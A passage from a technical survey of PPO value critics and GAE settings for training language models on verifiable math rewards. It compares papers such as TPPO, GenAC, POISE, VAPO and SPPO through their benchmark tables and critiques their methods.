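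| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.62 | 40.74 |
| DAPO | 16.00 | 42.34 |
| PPO, squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| PPO, two outcomes | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| PPO, one-hot | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| PPO, two-hot | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 18.74 | 48.06 |

The last column, pass@256, is very sensitive to small improvements on hard problems. If the chance of solving a problem rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, average accuracy on it rises by only 0.3 points, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 64%. This may be why the two-outcome classifier improved pass@256 by 7 points without improving average accuracy.

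Zhou and colleagues conclude that classification and extra outputs cannot fully explain the gain, and they think smoothing the target helps. But the targets they compare are very similar. With $\lambda = 1$, the return is always 0 or 1, so the target never puts any weight on the middle bins. For a return of 1, the two-hot target puts 92% in the bin that the one-hot target uses and 8% in the next one. Yet their average scores differ by 2.7 points, almost as much as the lead of HL-Gauss over squared error. Tiny changes in the target may affect training this much, or runs may vary a lot by chance. The paper gives one score per method, with no spread across random seeds.

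Chance is less likely to explain the whole gain because scores also rose in other experiments. The average rose from 15.3% to 17.2% with Qwen3-4B-Base. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 37.5% to 39.2% on mathematics with a code interpreter, and from 44.9% to 47.1% on questions that required a search engine. The larger head barely increased training time.

The squared-error and HL-Gauss runs used the same policy loss, learning rates and 30 steps of critic pretraining, but the two methods may not have been equally well tuned. Zhou and colleagues tried three widths for the normal curve in HL-Gauss and report the best as their main result, using the same benchmarks to choose the width and to measure the result. Widening the curve from 0.009 to 0.012 lowered the average from 18.74% to 17.00%, only 1.1 points above squared error. They do not describe a similar search for the squared-error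 critic.

### Calibration and unequal advantages

To explain the gain, Zhou and colleagues looked at the advantages that each critic produced. Since the advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is the outcome minus the predicted value, a critic that predicts too high a value shrinks the positive advantages of correct responses and enlarges the negative advantages of wrong ones. They measured the average advantage on problems from the 2024 AIME, leaving out problems that the policy always or never solved:

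| Training step | Squared error: correct | Squared error: wrong | HL-Gauss: correct | HL-Gauss: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +0.777 | −0.104 | +0.670 | −0.226 |
| 90 | +0.512 | −0.404 | +0.527 | −0.360 |
| 150 | +0.312 | −0.538 | +0.472 | −0.403 |
| 300 | +0.227 | −0.597 | +0.458 | −0.466 |

By step 300, the squared-error critic penalised wrong responses 2.6 times as strongly as it rewarded correct ones, while HL-Gauss penalised and rewarded them about equally. On average, the squared-error critic predicted 0.77 for correct responses and 0.60 for wrong ones, while HL-Gauss predicted 0.54 and 0.47. The squared-error critic separated correct from wrong responses better, but its predictions were higher overall.

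A direct test suggests that they were too high. Zhou and colleagues cut AIME responses at four positions and sampled 256 continuations from each. Training with HL-Gauss instead of squared error lowered the Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, by 19%. The improvement was largest where the policy had less than a 50% chance of success, with the score falling from 0.296 to 0.121. HL-Gauss was still far from perfectly calibrated, as its worst group of predictions was off by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.42 for squared-error training.

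An accurate critic's advantages average zero, so if a share $p$ of responses succeed, the ratio of the average penalty to the average reward should be $p/(1-p)$, or 0.43 for a success rate of 30%. Equal average penalties and rewards are therefore not in themselves a sign of accuracy.

Whitening the advantages subtracts the batch mean, so it may also remove the imbalance before the policy is updated, although Zhou and colleagues argue that whitening preserves it. If half the tokens come from correct responses, subtracting the mean changes the squared-error averages at step 300 to +0.412 and −0.412, before division by the standard deviation. Better calibration could still help by reducing errors that differ from problem to problem, which whitening does not remove. The measurements also come from AIME test problems, so they do not show how unequal the advantages were on the problems that PPO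 trained on.

### Adding up changes in log-odds

Wang and colleagues changed how the critic builds its predictions. Their method, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), uses the fact that with a final reward $R$ of 0 or 1, the value is the probability of success. Bayes' rule then gives the effect of each new token on the odds of success:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1 - V(s_{t+1})} = \frac{V(s_t)}{1 - V(s_t)} \times \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R = 1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R = 0)}$$

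The last fraction compares how often the policy writes this token in responses that go on to succeed with how often it does so in responses that fail. Suppose the value is 0.5, which means odds of 1. A token that is three times as common in successful responses raises the odds to 3 and the value to 0.75. If the next token is six times as common in failed responses, the odds fall to 0.5 and the value to 0.33.

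Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds at any point are the starting log-odds plus one change for each token. TPPO's critic follows this structure. It outputs a number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big)$$

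The critic needs no labels for individual steps. Wang and colleagues train every predicted value on the final outcome, using binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a two-outcome classifier. The gradient for the number at position $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_\phi(s_i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}\big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big),$$

so each output learns from the errors of all the values that depend on it.

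Any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as such a sum, so TPPO mainly changes which sequences the critic learns easily. Li and colleagues found that neighbouring positions have very similar internal representations, which leads a standard critic to predict similar values for them. In TPPO, similar outputs at neighbouring positions instead make the value rise or fall steadily.

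Nothing guarantees that the outputs match the true changes in log-odds. Wang and colleagues report that the starting log-odds averaged −0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The critic therefore began at a value of about 0.49 for nearly every problem, and any adjustment for difficulty had to come later in the response.

### TPPO's results and ablation

Wang and colleagues trained several policies on mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1 and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

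| Policy | Responses per prompt | PPO (%) | GRPO (%) | TPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4 | – | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0 | – | 64.1 |

TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points on the two base models with eight responses per prompt. Its lead over PPO was smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where TPPO scored 19.9%, PPO 16.3% and GRPO 19.0%. On programming with Qwen3.5-9B, TPPO led PPO by an average of 7.0 points over five benchmarks. Much of that lead came from LiveCodeBench, where PPO lowered the score from 61.9% to 57.6% and TPPO raised it to 73.1%. TPPO's average lead on the other four was 4.8 points.

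TPPO changes both the loss and the structure of the critic, so Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They plot the accuracy curves without giving exact scores:

| | Standard critic | Summed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Ordinary PPO | Got worse early and stayed well below the rest |
| Binary cross-entropy | Better than ordinary PPO | TPPO, the best of the four |

They conclude that most of the gain comes from summing the outputs, although summing helped with cross-entropy and hurt with squared error. The sigmoid may explain the difference. If the critic predicts 0.99 for a response that fails, the gradient with respect to the total log-odds is 0.99 under cross-entropy but only 0.02 under squared error. A critic that adds up thousands of outputs can easily become overconfident, and squared error then corrects it very slowly.

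Changing the loss alone did not help the critic track progress. With the policy held fixed, Wang and colleagues found that a standard critic trained with cross-entropy predicted the direction of change correctly 50.7% of the time, about the same as with squared error and two points less than TPPO. TPPO raised policy accuracy by 8 points, which seems surprising given such a small improvement in tracking. Its predictions were also closer to the Monte Carlo values at every position tested on AIME responses, so a better overall baseline may explain more of the gain than better tracking of individual steps.

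Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO improved the sign accuracy of the advantages by 15 to 20 points at the last four checkpoints, but this measure is a poor test of the critic. With $\lambda = 1$, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage to a correct response and a negative one to a wrong response. The sign can differ from the Monte Carlo reference only if the prediction is outside that range, or if every continuation had the same outcome as the original response, which makes the reference exactly 0.

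The second case probably explains most of the improvement. Each critic was tested on its own policy's responses, and the Monte Carlo value changed between neighbouring positions more often in TPPO's responses than in PPO's. At the first checkpoint, this difference was 1.9 points and the gain in sign accuracy was 1.8 points. At the last checkpoint, they were 19.0 and 19.4 points.

The PPO baseline used the same training data and learning rates as TPPO, but it used the clipped squared error. TPPO's loss formula has no clip, so part of any difference in results may come from removing it. Wang and colleagues mention pretraining the critic for a separate comparison of $\lambda$ values but not for the main runs.

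### Critics that write out their reasoning

A standard critic has a fixed number of layers, so it computes the value in a fixed number of sequential steps. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan and colleagues argue that this is too few. Predicting success can require working out much of the solution, and theorists have constructed tasks whose values no network of fixed depth can compute, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. A critic that writes out its reasoning gets more sequential steps.

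Their method, Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), splits a response into segments of about 120 tokens. At each boundary the critic writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and a score from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. The prompt also tells the critic the policy's size and recent average reward. The critic trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1 - (R - \hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its predicted value. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is

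$$1 - p(1-p) - (\hat v - p)^2,$$

which is highest when the critic predicts $p$.

Before training any policy, Shan and colleagues compared standard and reasoning critics on unfinished responses from Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. The standard critics' error hardly fell with size and varied sharply between seeds. The reasoning critics had lower error at every size, and larger ones did better.

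The failure to improve with size is consistent with the complexity argument, but if the network's depth were the main limit, all seeds should reach about the same error, and they did not. This variation suggests that the standard critics were also hard to train, as one would expect when each unfinished response comes with only one noisy outcome.

The reasoning critic was also better at choosing the best of several possible next segments:

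| Candidates | Chance (%) | Standard critic (%) | Reasoning critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

Better value estimates improved the policy only slightly. After 200 training steps on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, a single run of GenAC averaged 51.90% over six benchmarks. Three runs of VC-PPO, which pretrains a standard critic, averaged 50.39%, 51.23% and 50.93%, so GenAC was 1.05 points above their mean and 0.67 above the best. Nearly all its lead came from two mathematics competitions for school students, the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC. On the other four benchmarks, GenAC was within about half a point of VC-PPO's mean.

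In the test of value estimates, Shan and colleagues tuned the standard critic more than the reasoning critic, trying five learning rates and two training lengths for each model size. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ worked best at 8 billion parameters, but VC-PPO's critic used $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in the policy runs. A higher rate may suit a critic that has to follow a changing policy, but the paper does not compare rates in that setting.

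GenAC needs about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO because its critic generates roughly 2.5 tokens for every token of the policy's response. Shan and colleagues calculate that scoring only five segments per response would reduce this to about 1.2 times, but they did not test how well the policy would then learn.

Their VC-PPO runs are also useful for judging TPPO, since both teams trained Qwen3-8B-Base with eight responses per prompt and report five of the same benchmarks:

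| Benchmark | PPO, Wang and colleagues (%) | TPPO (%) | VC-PPO, mean of three runs (%) | GenAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.5 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| MATH-500 | 78.8 | 85.4 | 88.0 | 87.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 42.0 | 50.2 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Minerva | 40.8 | 49.8 | 43.8 | 43.3 |

The training problems and test settings differed, so we cannot rank the methods from the table. But a standard critic in Shan and colleagues' setup scored about as well as TPPO or better on four of the five benchmarks. GRPO also scored much higher there than in Wang and colleagues' runs. TPPO's lead of 8.4 points may therefore be specific to a setup in which the baselines did poorly, and could be smaller in a stronger setup.

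### Reading values from the policy itself

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) avoid a separate critic. Their method, POISE, predicts the reward from the policy's internal representations, which training already computes. It averages the representations of the last few prompt tokens and the last few reasoning tokens, and adds three measures of the policy's uncertainty about its next tokens. A linear regression then predicts the value from these inputs, which total 5,123 numbers for Qwen3-4B.

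A baseline biases the update if it depends on the response being scored. Suppose the regression predicts 0.9 for a correct response with reward 1, and 0.1 for a wrong response with reward 0. The advantages would be 0.1 and −0.1, so the baseline would cancel most of the learning signal. POISE therefore samples two responses to each prompt and uses each response's representations to predict the baseline for the other. Training also uses the other response's reward as the target, so the regression learns to estimate the policy's success rate on the prompt.

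Choi and colleagues tested these choices by training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.8 |
| POISE, baseline from the same response | 1 | 40.7 |
| POISE, baseline from the prompt only | 1 | 47.5 |
| PPO with a full-sized critic | 1 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1 |

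Predicting the baseline from the same response lowered performance by 9.4 points, which shows how much the bias matters. The 0.8-point lead over PPO is much weaker evidence, since Shan and colleagues' three VC-PPO runs differed by as much when only the random seed changed.

POISE would be useful even if it only matched PPO's performance, because it avoids the memory and computation of a full-sized critic. POISE gives every token in a response the same baseline, while PPO's critic predicts a separate value for each token. If the two perform about equally well, PPO's critic probably contributes little beyond an estimate of the problem's difficulty, as the direct tests of standard critics also suggest.

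Choi and colleagues also trained on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and questions about tables. POISE averaged 58.1% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 56.8% for DAPO, and they report that it beat PPO with both policies they tested. They argue that such varied training needs many different prompts in each batch. For a fixed total of $B$ responses, with $m$ per prompt, the variance of the policy gradient is

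$$\frac{1}{B}\big(\Sigma_w + m\,\Sigma_b\big),$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variance between responses to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ is the variance between prompts. POISE needs fewer responses per prompt than DAPO, which used eight. PPO can work with only one, so for the same number of responses it can include twice as many prompts as POISE.

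## Estimating the advantage: the discount and the GAE parameter

PPO estimates the advantage from the rewards and the value model's predictions, using the discount $\gamma$ and the GAE parameter $\lambda$. Both reduce the influence of later tokens on the advantage. The discount also changes the policy's training objective, while $\lambda$ only changes how PPO estimates the advantage. With an exact value model, any fixed $\lambda$ gives the right advantage on average, but a discount below 1 still changes which responses training favours.

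### The discount

With a single final reward $R$, the return from the first token of a $T$-token response is $\gamma^{T-1}R$. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct answer that scores 1 returns about 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.14 after 2,000. If wrong answers score 0, the policy would get a higher return from 1,000-token responses that are right half the time (0.18 on average) than from 2,000-token responses that are always right. If wrong answers score −1, the discount also gives the policy an incentive to make wrong responses longer. An accurate critic does not remove these incentives, because it predicts the discounted return.

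*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics and reasoning problems with rewards of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. With a discount below 1, responses became shorter and the policy struggled to improve. The paper gives no scores for this comparison, but the result agrees in direction with the arithmetic above. The other language-model experiments in this section all used $\gamma = 1$.

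### What λ trades off

Let $e_t = V(s_t) - V^\pi(s_t)$ be the critic's error, where $V^\pi$ is the true value. At $\gamma = 1$, the GAE estimate splits into four parts:

$$\hat A_t \;=\; \underbrace{A_t}_{\text{true advantage}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^l A_{t+l}}_{\text{noise}} \;-\; \underbrace{e_t}_{\text{baseline error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1} e_{t+l}}_{\text{bias}}$$

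The noise comes from good and bad choices later in the response, and it averages out to zero over many continuations. The baseline error does not depend on the chosen token, so it adds no bias to the policy gradient. The last part, the errors in the predictions after the token, depends on which token the policy chose, so it can push the policy towards the wrong one.

The noise disappears at $\lambda = 0$, and the bias disappears at $\lambda = 1$ because the later predictions cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$, the return minus the predicted value. Sampling more responses reduces the noise but not the bias. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on how accurate the critic is and how many responses go into each update.

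### Why 0.95 became the default, and why length matters

Yuan and colleagues trace the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive at many steps. If a robot gets a reward with independent noise at each of 1,000 steps, the return has 1,000 times the variance of one reward. Most of that variance comes from steps that the current movement hardly affects. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the weights on the TD errors add up to at most 20, so GAE effectively covers about 20 steps and excludes most of the later noise.

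A response with a single reward of 0 or 1 has a return variance of at most 0.25, whether it contains 50 tokens or 50,000, so there is much less noise to remove.

However, a low $\lambda$ does become more harmful as responses get longer. Since $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, a token 100 places from the end gets almost none of the final reward directly. In a long response, the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from changes in the critic's predictions, and Li and colleagues found that those predictions hardly change within a response.

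Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 throughout a correct response of 5,000 tokens. At $\lambda = 1$, every token has an advantage of 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.95$, only the last token has that advantage, and it shrinks by 5% with each step backwards. The last 100 tokens get 99.4% of the total advantage. In a mathematics problem, those tokens may do little more than state the answer, so PPO would barely reinforce the reasoning that led to it.

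The TPPO paper gives a formula for the difference between neighbouring tokens, which applies whatever the critic predicts. Wang and colleagues show that, before the last token,

$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) - (1-\lambda)\hat A_{t+1}.$$

If the critic predicts the same value at every token, the first two terms on the right cancel. All tokens then get equal credit at $\lambda = 1$, and at any lower $\lambda$ their credit depends only on their distance from the end of the response.

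### Separate values for the critic and the policy

In many implementations, $\lambda$ also determines the critic's training target, which is the advantage estimate plus the critic's earlier prediction. With a single final reward, this target is

$$\hat G_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}V(s_{t+l}) + \lambda^{T-t}R.$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic's predictions make up 99.4% of the target for a token 100 tokens from the end. The target also moves whenever the critic changes, which can make training unstable.

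Yuan and colleagues proposed decoupled GAE, which uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's target and a lower value, such as 0.95, for the policy's advantages. Calculating the GAE sum twice from the same stored predictions adds negligible computation. They argue that noisy targets do little harm to the critic, because its squared-error loss trains it to predict their average, while the policy gradient is more sensitive to noise.

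The best evidence for decoupling comes from *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance recipe that builds on VC-PPO. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with verifiable rewards and reached 60% on the 2024 AIME. Without decoupled GAE, the score fell to 33%. They attribute the drop to decay of the reward signal, which suggests that the critic in that run trained with $\lambda$ below 1.

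The VC-PPO ablation is weaker evidence that the critic needs a high $\lambda$, because its run without decoupling may have used $\lambda = 1$ for both the critic and the policy. If so, the ablation raised the policy's $\lambda$ without changing the critic's.

### Whether an inaccurate critic adds bias

Yuan and colleagues also claim that decoupled GAE can use any value function without adding bias to the policy gradient. Their proof rewrites the GAE advantage as a weighted average of returns computed over different numbers of tokens, minus $V(s_t)$, then drops $V(s_t)$ because it is a baseline. Dropping it is correct, but every return that stops before the end of the response still contains a prediction, $V(s_{t+n})$. These predictions remain in the final formula whenever $\lambda < 1$, and they can add bias because they depend on the chosen token.

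For example, suppose the policy can choose between token A, after which it succeeds 60% of the time, and token B, after which it succeeds 40% of the time. The critic has them the wrong way round and predicts 0.4 at every later position after A and 0.6 after B. If $n$ tokens remain after the choice, the average advantage of A exceeds that of B by

$$-0.2\,(1-\lambda^n) + 0.2\,\lambda^n = 0.2\,(2\lambda^n - 1).$$

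At $\lambda = 1$ the difference is 0.2, the correct value. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it is positive only if 13 or fewer tokens remain. When more remain, PPO reinforces the worse token, and a larger batch only makes it do so more consistently.

The proof does support the narrower claim that the critic and the policy can use different values of $\lambda$, because the $\lambda$ used to train the critic affects the policy only through the critic's predictions.

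An error that stays the same throughout a response does less harm. If the critic's predictions are always 0.1 too high, the error in the baseline and the bias from later predictions nearly cancel, except towards the end. The token that ends the response has no later predictions to offset its baseline error, so its advantage is 0.1 too low, which slightly favours continuing. A critic whose predictions are too low favours stopping, as in the runs where starting the critic from the reward model shortened responses.

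### Adjusting λ to the length of the response

A fixed $\lambda$ looks the same number of tokens ahead in short and long responses. VAPO instead makes the sum of the weights proportional to the response length $l$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, as Yue and colleagues used, the policy's advantages look ahead by about 5% of the response. The critic's target keeps $\lambda = 1$. The table shows how much of the final reward's weight remains after decaying over the whole response.

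| Response length | $\lambda$ from the rule | Remaining weight with the rule | Remaining weight at $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | $2.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | about $10^{-223}$ |

The rule makes the decay nearly the same relative to length, but does not remove it. For long responses, the weight remaining at the first token is close to

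$$\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}\right)^{l} \approx e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9},$$

and for short ones it is even smaller. A token a tenth of the way back from the end keeps about 14% of the final reward, and one a quarter of the way back keeps less than 1%. The first three quarters of any response therefore still learn almost entirely from the critic. For the first token to keep a tenth of the final reward's weight, $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.43.

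The rule does help in the middle of long responses, because it raises the look-ahead in a 10,000-token response from about 20 tokens to 500. For responses shorter than 400 tokens, however, it gives a $\lambda$ below 0.95. At 20 tokens $\lambda$ is 0, and for even shorter responses it is negative, so an implementation needs a minimum value for $\lambda$.

Without the length-adaptive rule for $\lambda$, VAPO's AIME score fell from 60% to 45%. This suggests that $\lambda = 0.95$ was too low for its long chains of thought, since 0.95 is the fixed value that Yue and colleagues criticise. They did not test $\lambda = 1$ for the policy, so the result does not show that the rule beats it.

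*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (Shao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls the rule an intuitive heuristic and questions whether its formula is the best one. It suggests that results may be sensitive to $\alpha$ but reports no experiments.

In theory, the rule can bias the advantage estimate because it uses the length of the finished response, which depends on tokens written after the one being scored. With a fixed $\lambda$ and an exact critic, later TD errors average zero. If longer responses fail more often, the rule gives the errors in failing responses more weight, and the weighted average is no longer zero. Some of this shift is the same for every possible next token and does no harm, but the rest is a bias that even a perfect critic would not remove. Nobody has measured the size of this bias in these experiments.

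### Evidence for values below 1

The best evidence for a policy $\lambda$ below 1 comes from Yuan and colleagues. In their VC-PPO setup, with verifiable rewards and an 8,000-token context, they kept the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 and varied only the policy's:

| Test | Policy's $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt (%) | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
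| AIME, solved within 32 attempts (%) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA (%) | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
| Codeforces (%) | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

All three lower values beat $\lambda = 1$ on every measure, and Yuan and colleagues recommend a value of at least 0.95 but less than 1. The table gives one score per setting with no spread across random seeds, so the small differences between 0.95 and 0.99 mean little. The 12.5-point drop between 0.99 and 1 is less likely to be noise.

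Going from 0.99 to 1 makes GAE look much further ahead, from about 100 tokens to the whole response, which could be several thousand tokens long. A value of 0.999 would look ahead about 1,000 tokens, but Yuan and colleagues did not test anything between 0.99 and 1.

The result at 0.9 is also surprising, because with a look-ahead of only 10 tokens, the policy must have learned either from the critic's predictions or from the last few dozen tokens of each response. If it learned mostly from the predictions, this critic was much better at tracking progress than those in the direct tests of accuracy. That is possible, since those tests covered policies of at most 8 billion parameters, while Yuan and colleagues used a larger model and pretrained its critic.

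### Evidence for λ = 1

Hu and colleagues found the opposite when they compared $\lambda = 1$ with 0.95 during large-scale training from Qwen2.5 base models. At $\lambda = 1$, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. At 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable. In a separate comparison on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, $\lambda = 1$ without a KL loss also gave the most stable training and the best final performance.

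Open-Reasoner-Zero's finished 32-billion-parameter model, trained with $\lambda = 1$, scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME and 92.2% on MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model with GRPO, scored 47.0% and 91.6%. Open-Reasoner-Zero needed about a tenth as many training steps. PPO can therefore work well on long responses with $\lambda = 1$, but the two projects used different data and batches, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of $\lambda$.

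Two features of Hu and colleagues' training could explain why they preferred $\lambda = 1$. Their critic started with a random value head, and they don't mention pretraining it, so a lower $\lambda$ would have made the policy updates rely more on poor value predictions from the start. They also sampled 64 responses to each of 128 prompts before every policy update, and averaging over these 8,192 responses removes much of the noise that $\lambda = 1$ adds.

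It is also unclear whether the instability at 0.95 came from using $\lambda$ for the critic or for the policy. Hu and colleagues define the critic's target as the full return, but they do not say whether they used that target in the comparison. If their program used the same $\lambda$ for both, as many do, the critic's target may have caused most of the instability. Changing only the policy's $\lambda$, as Yuan and colleagues did, would settle this.

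Critic pretraining cannot explain all the disagreement. In *Start Classifying*, Zhou and colleagues pretrained the critic for 30 steps and still found $\lambda = 1$ best for the policy, though they report no scores for other values of $\lambda$. Their responses had at most 3,072 tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues also chose $\lambda = 1$ when they tuned PPO on responses of up to 1,024 tokens.

The TPPO experiments tested $\lambda$ values of 1, 0.95 and 0 for the policy, with the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1 and 200 steps of critic pretraining. TPPO beat ordinary PPO at every setting. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about which $\lambda$ is best, so this experiment is better evidence for their critic than for any particular $\lambda$.

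Their main results include an indirect test of VAPO's rule. On Qwen3-4B-Base, a version of VAPO with length-adaptive $\lambda$ averaged 32.0% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.6% for PPO at $\lambda = 1$. On Qwen3-8B-Base, VAPO averaged 37.6% and PPO 37.5%. VAPO also used wider clipping and an extra loss on correct responses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rule, but it gives no sign that the rule improves on $\lambda = 1$ for responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

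### How λ works with preference rewards

All of these comparisons used verifiable rewards. In the preference experiments covered earlier, Zheng and colleagues normally used 0.9 for chat, and Huang and colleagues used 0.95 for summaries of at most 53 tokens. Their results show that values below 1 can work, but not that they work better than 1. Yuan and colleagues' argument that a single final score leaves little noise to remove also applies to preference rewards. They note that earlier work on human feedback made a similar point.

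The choice of $\lambda$ matters less for short responses. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token of a 53-token summary still gets 7% of the final score directly. In a 300-token chat answer at $\lambda = 0.9$, the first token gets practically none.

The KL penalty complicates the choice of $\lambda$ because it arrives at every token. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 200 places from the end gets less than 0.004% of the preference score directly, but the KL penalties on the next few tokens count almost in full. An accurate critic would make up the difference by predicting the score. With a flat critic, the model would learn mainly to stay close to the reference model at early tokens, and would learn to raise the score only at the last ones. Lowering $\lambda$ could then act like a stronger KL penalty, which might make preference training more stable for reasons unrelated to noise. A fair test would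 therefore retune $\beta$ and report the KL divergence at each value of $\lambda$.

### Advantages over segments

Another way to reduce decay is to estimate advantages over segments of text instead of single tokens. The simplest version gives every token in a segment the change in predicted value across it:

$$\hat A_{\text{segment}} = V(\text{end of segment}) - V(\text{start of segment})$$

This is GAE at $\lambda = 0$ with segments as the steps. For the last segment, the final reward replaces the end value. Wang and colleagues used it for the $\lambda = 0$ run in their TPPO experiments. VinePPO uses the same formula but estimates both values from sampled continuations, which avoids the critic's bias but takes much more computation.

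Applying $\lambda$ per segment instead of per token can also make the final reward's weight decay more slowly. If an 8,000-token response has 80 segments of 100 tokens, $\lambda = 0.95$ per segment leaves about 2% of that weight at the first segment, while the same value per token would leave practically none. A $\lambda$ of 0.95 per 100-token segment is roughly equivalent to 0.9995 per token.

Most single tokens change the chance of success very little, so errors in the critic can hide a token's effect. Changes across a longer segment, such as a whole step, may be larger and easier to detect. But a mistake and its correction get the same credit if they fall in the same segment, and the segment estimate is still biased when the critic misjudges the text at the boundaries.

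### One advantage for the whole response

Sequence-level PPO (SPPO) treats the whole response as a single segment. It comes from a different team with the same lead surname as TPPO's. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, train the critic to predict the chance of success from the prompt alone, then give every token the same advantage:

$$\hat A = R - V(s_1)$$

Here $s_1$ is the prompt before the policy writes anything. PPO at $\lambda = 1$ uses $R - V(s_t)$, so the formulas differ only in that PPO updates its baseline as the response goes on. Neither baseline changes the average policy gradient before clipping and whitening. The PPO runs that SPPO was compared against already used $\lambda = 1$, so removing bias from GAE cannot explain SPPO's gains, although its paper suggests that it does.

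With an exact critic, PPO's advantages would be less noisy than SPPO's. Suppose a problem has a 50% success rate and one step halfway through a response decides the outcome. After that step, an exact token-level critic predicts 0 or 1, so the remaining tokens get an advantage of 0. SPPO gives all of them 0.5 or −0.5, although they no longer affect the result. SPPO should do better only if the token-level critic adds more noise than it removes, or if predicting from the prompt is easier to learn.

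The SPPO paper describes a "tail effect", in which the PPO critic separates correct from incorrect responses only near the end. This lateness is the critic's weakness, and it fits the flat predictions in other studies. The paper objects instead that the advantages of correct responses vanish after the separation, but advantages should vanish once the outcome is settled, as they would with an exact critic.

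Wang and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models on mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1, no KL penalty and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The TPPO paper later ran SPPO as one of its baselines. The two papers used different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Policy | PPO at $\lambda = 1$ (%) | SPPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, SPPO | 1.5 billion | 44.1 | 48.1 |
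| Wang and colleagues, SPPO | 7 billion | 56.4 | 58.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, TPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base, 8 responses per prompt | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, TPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base, 8 responses per prompt | 37.5 | 38.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, TPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base, 1 response per prompt | 37.4 | 37.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, TPPO | Qwen3-4B, 1 response per prompt | 54.0 | 55.4 |

SPPO beat PPO by 4.0 and 1.7 points in its own paper, but by an average of only 0.7 points in the TPPO paper's four comparisons. The 4.0-point gap is partly due to a weak PPO run, which left the 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly below its starting score of 45.0%.

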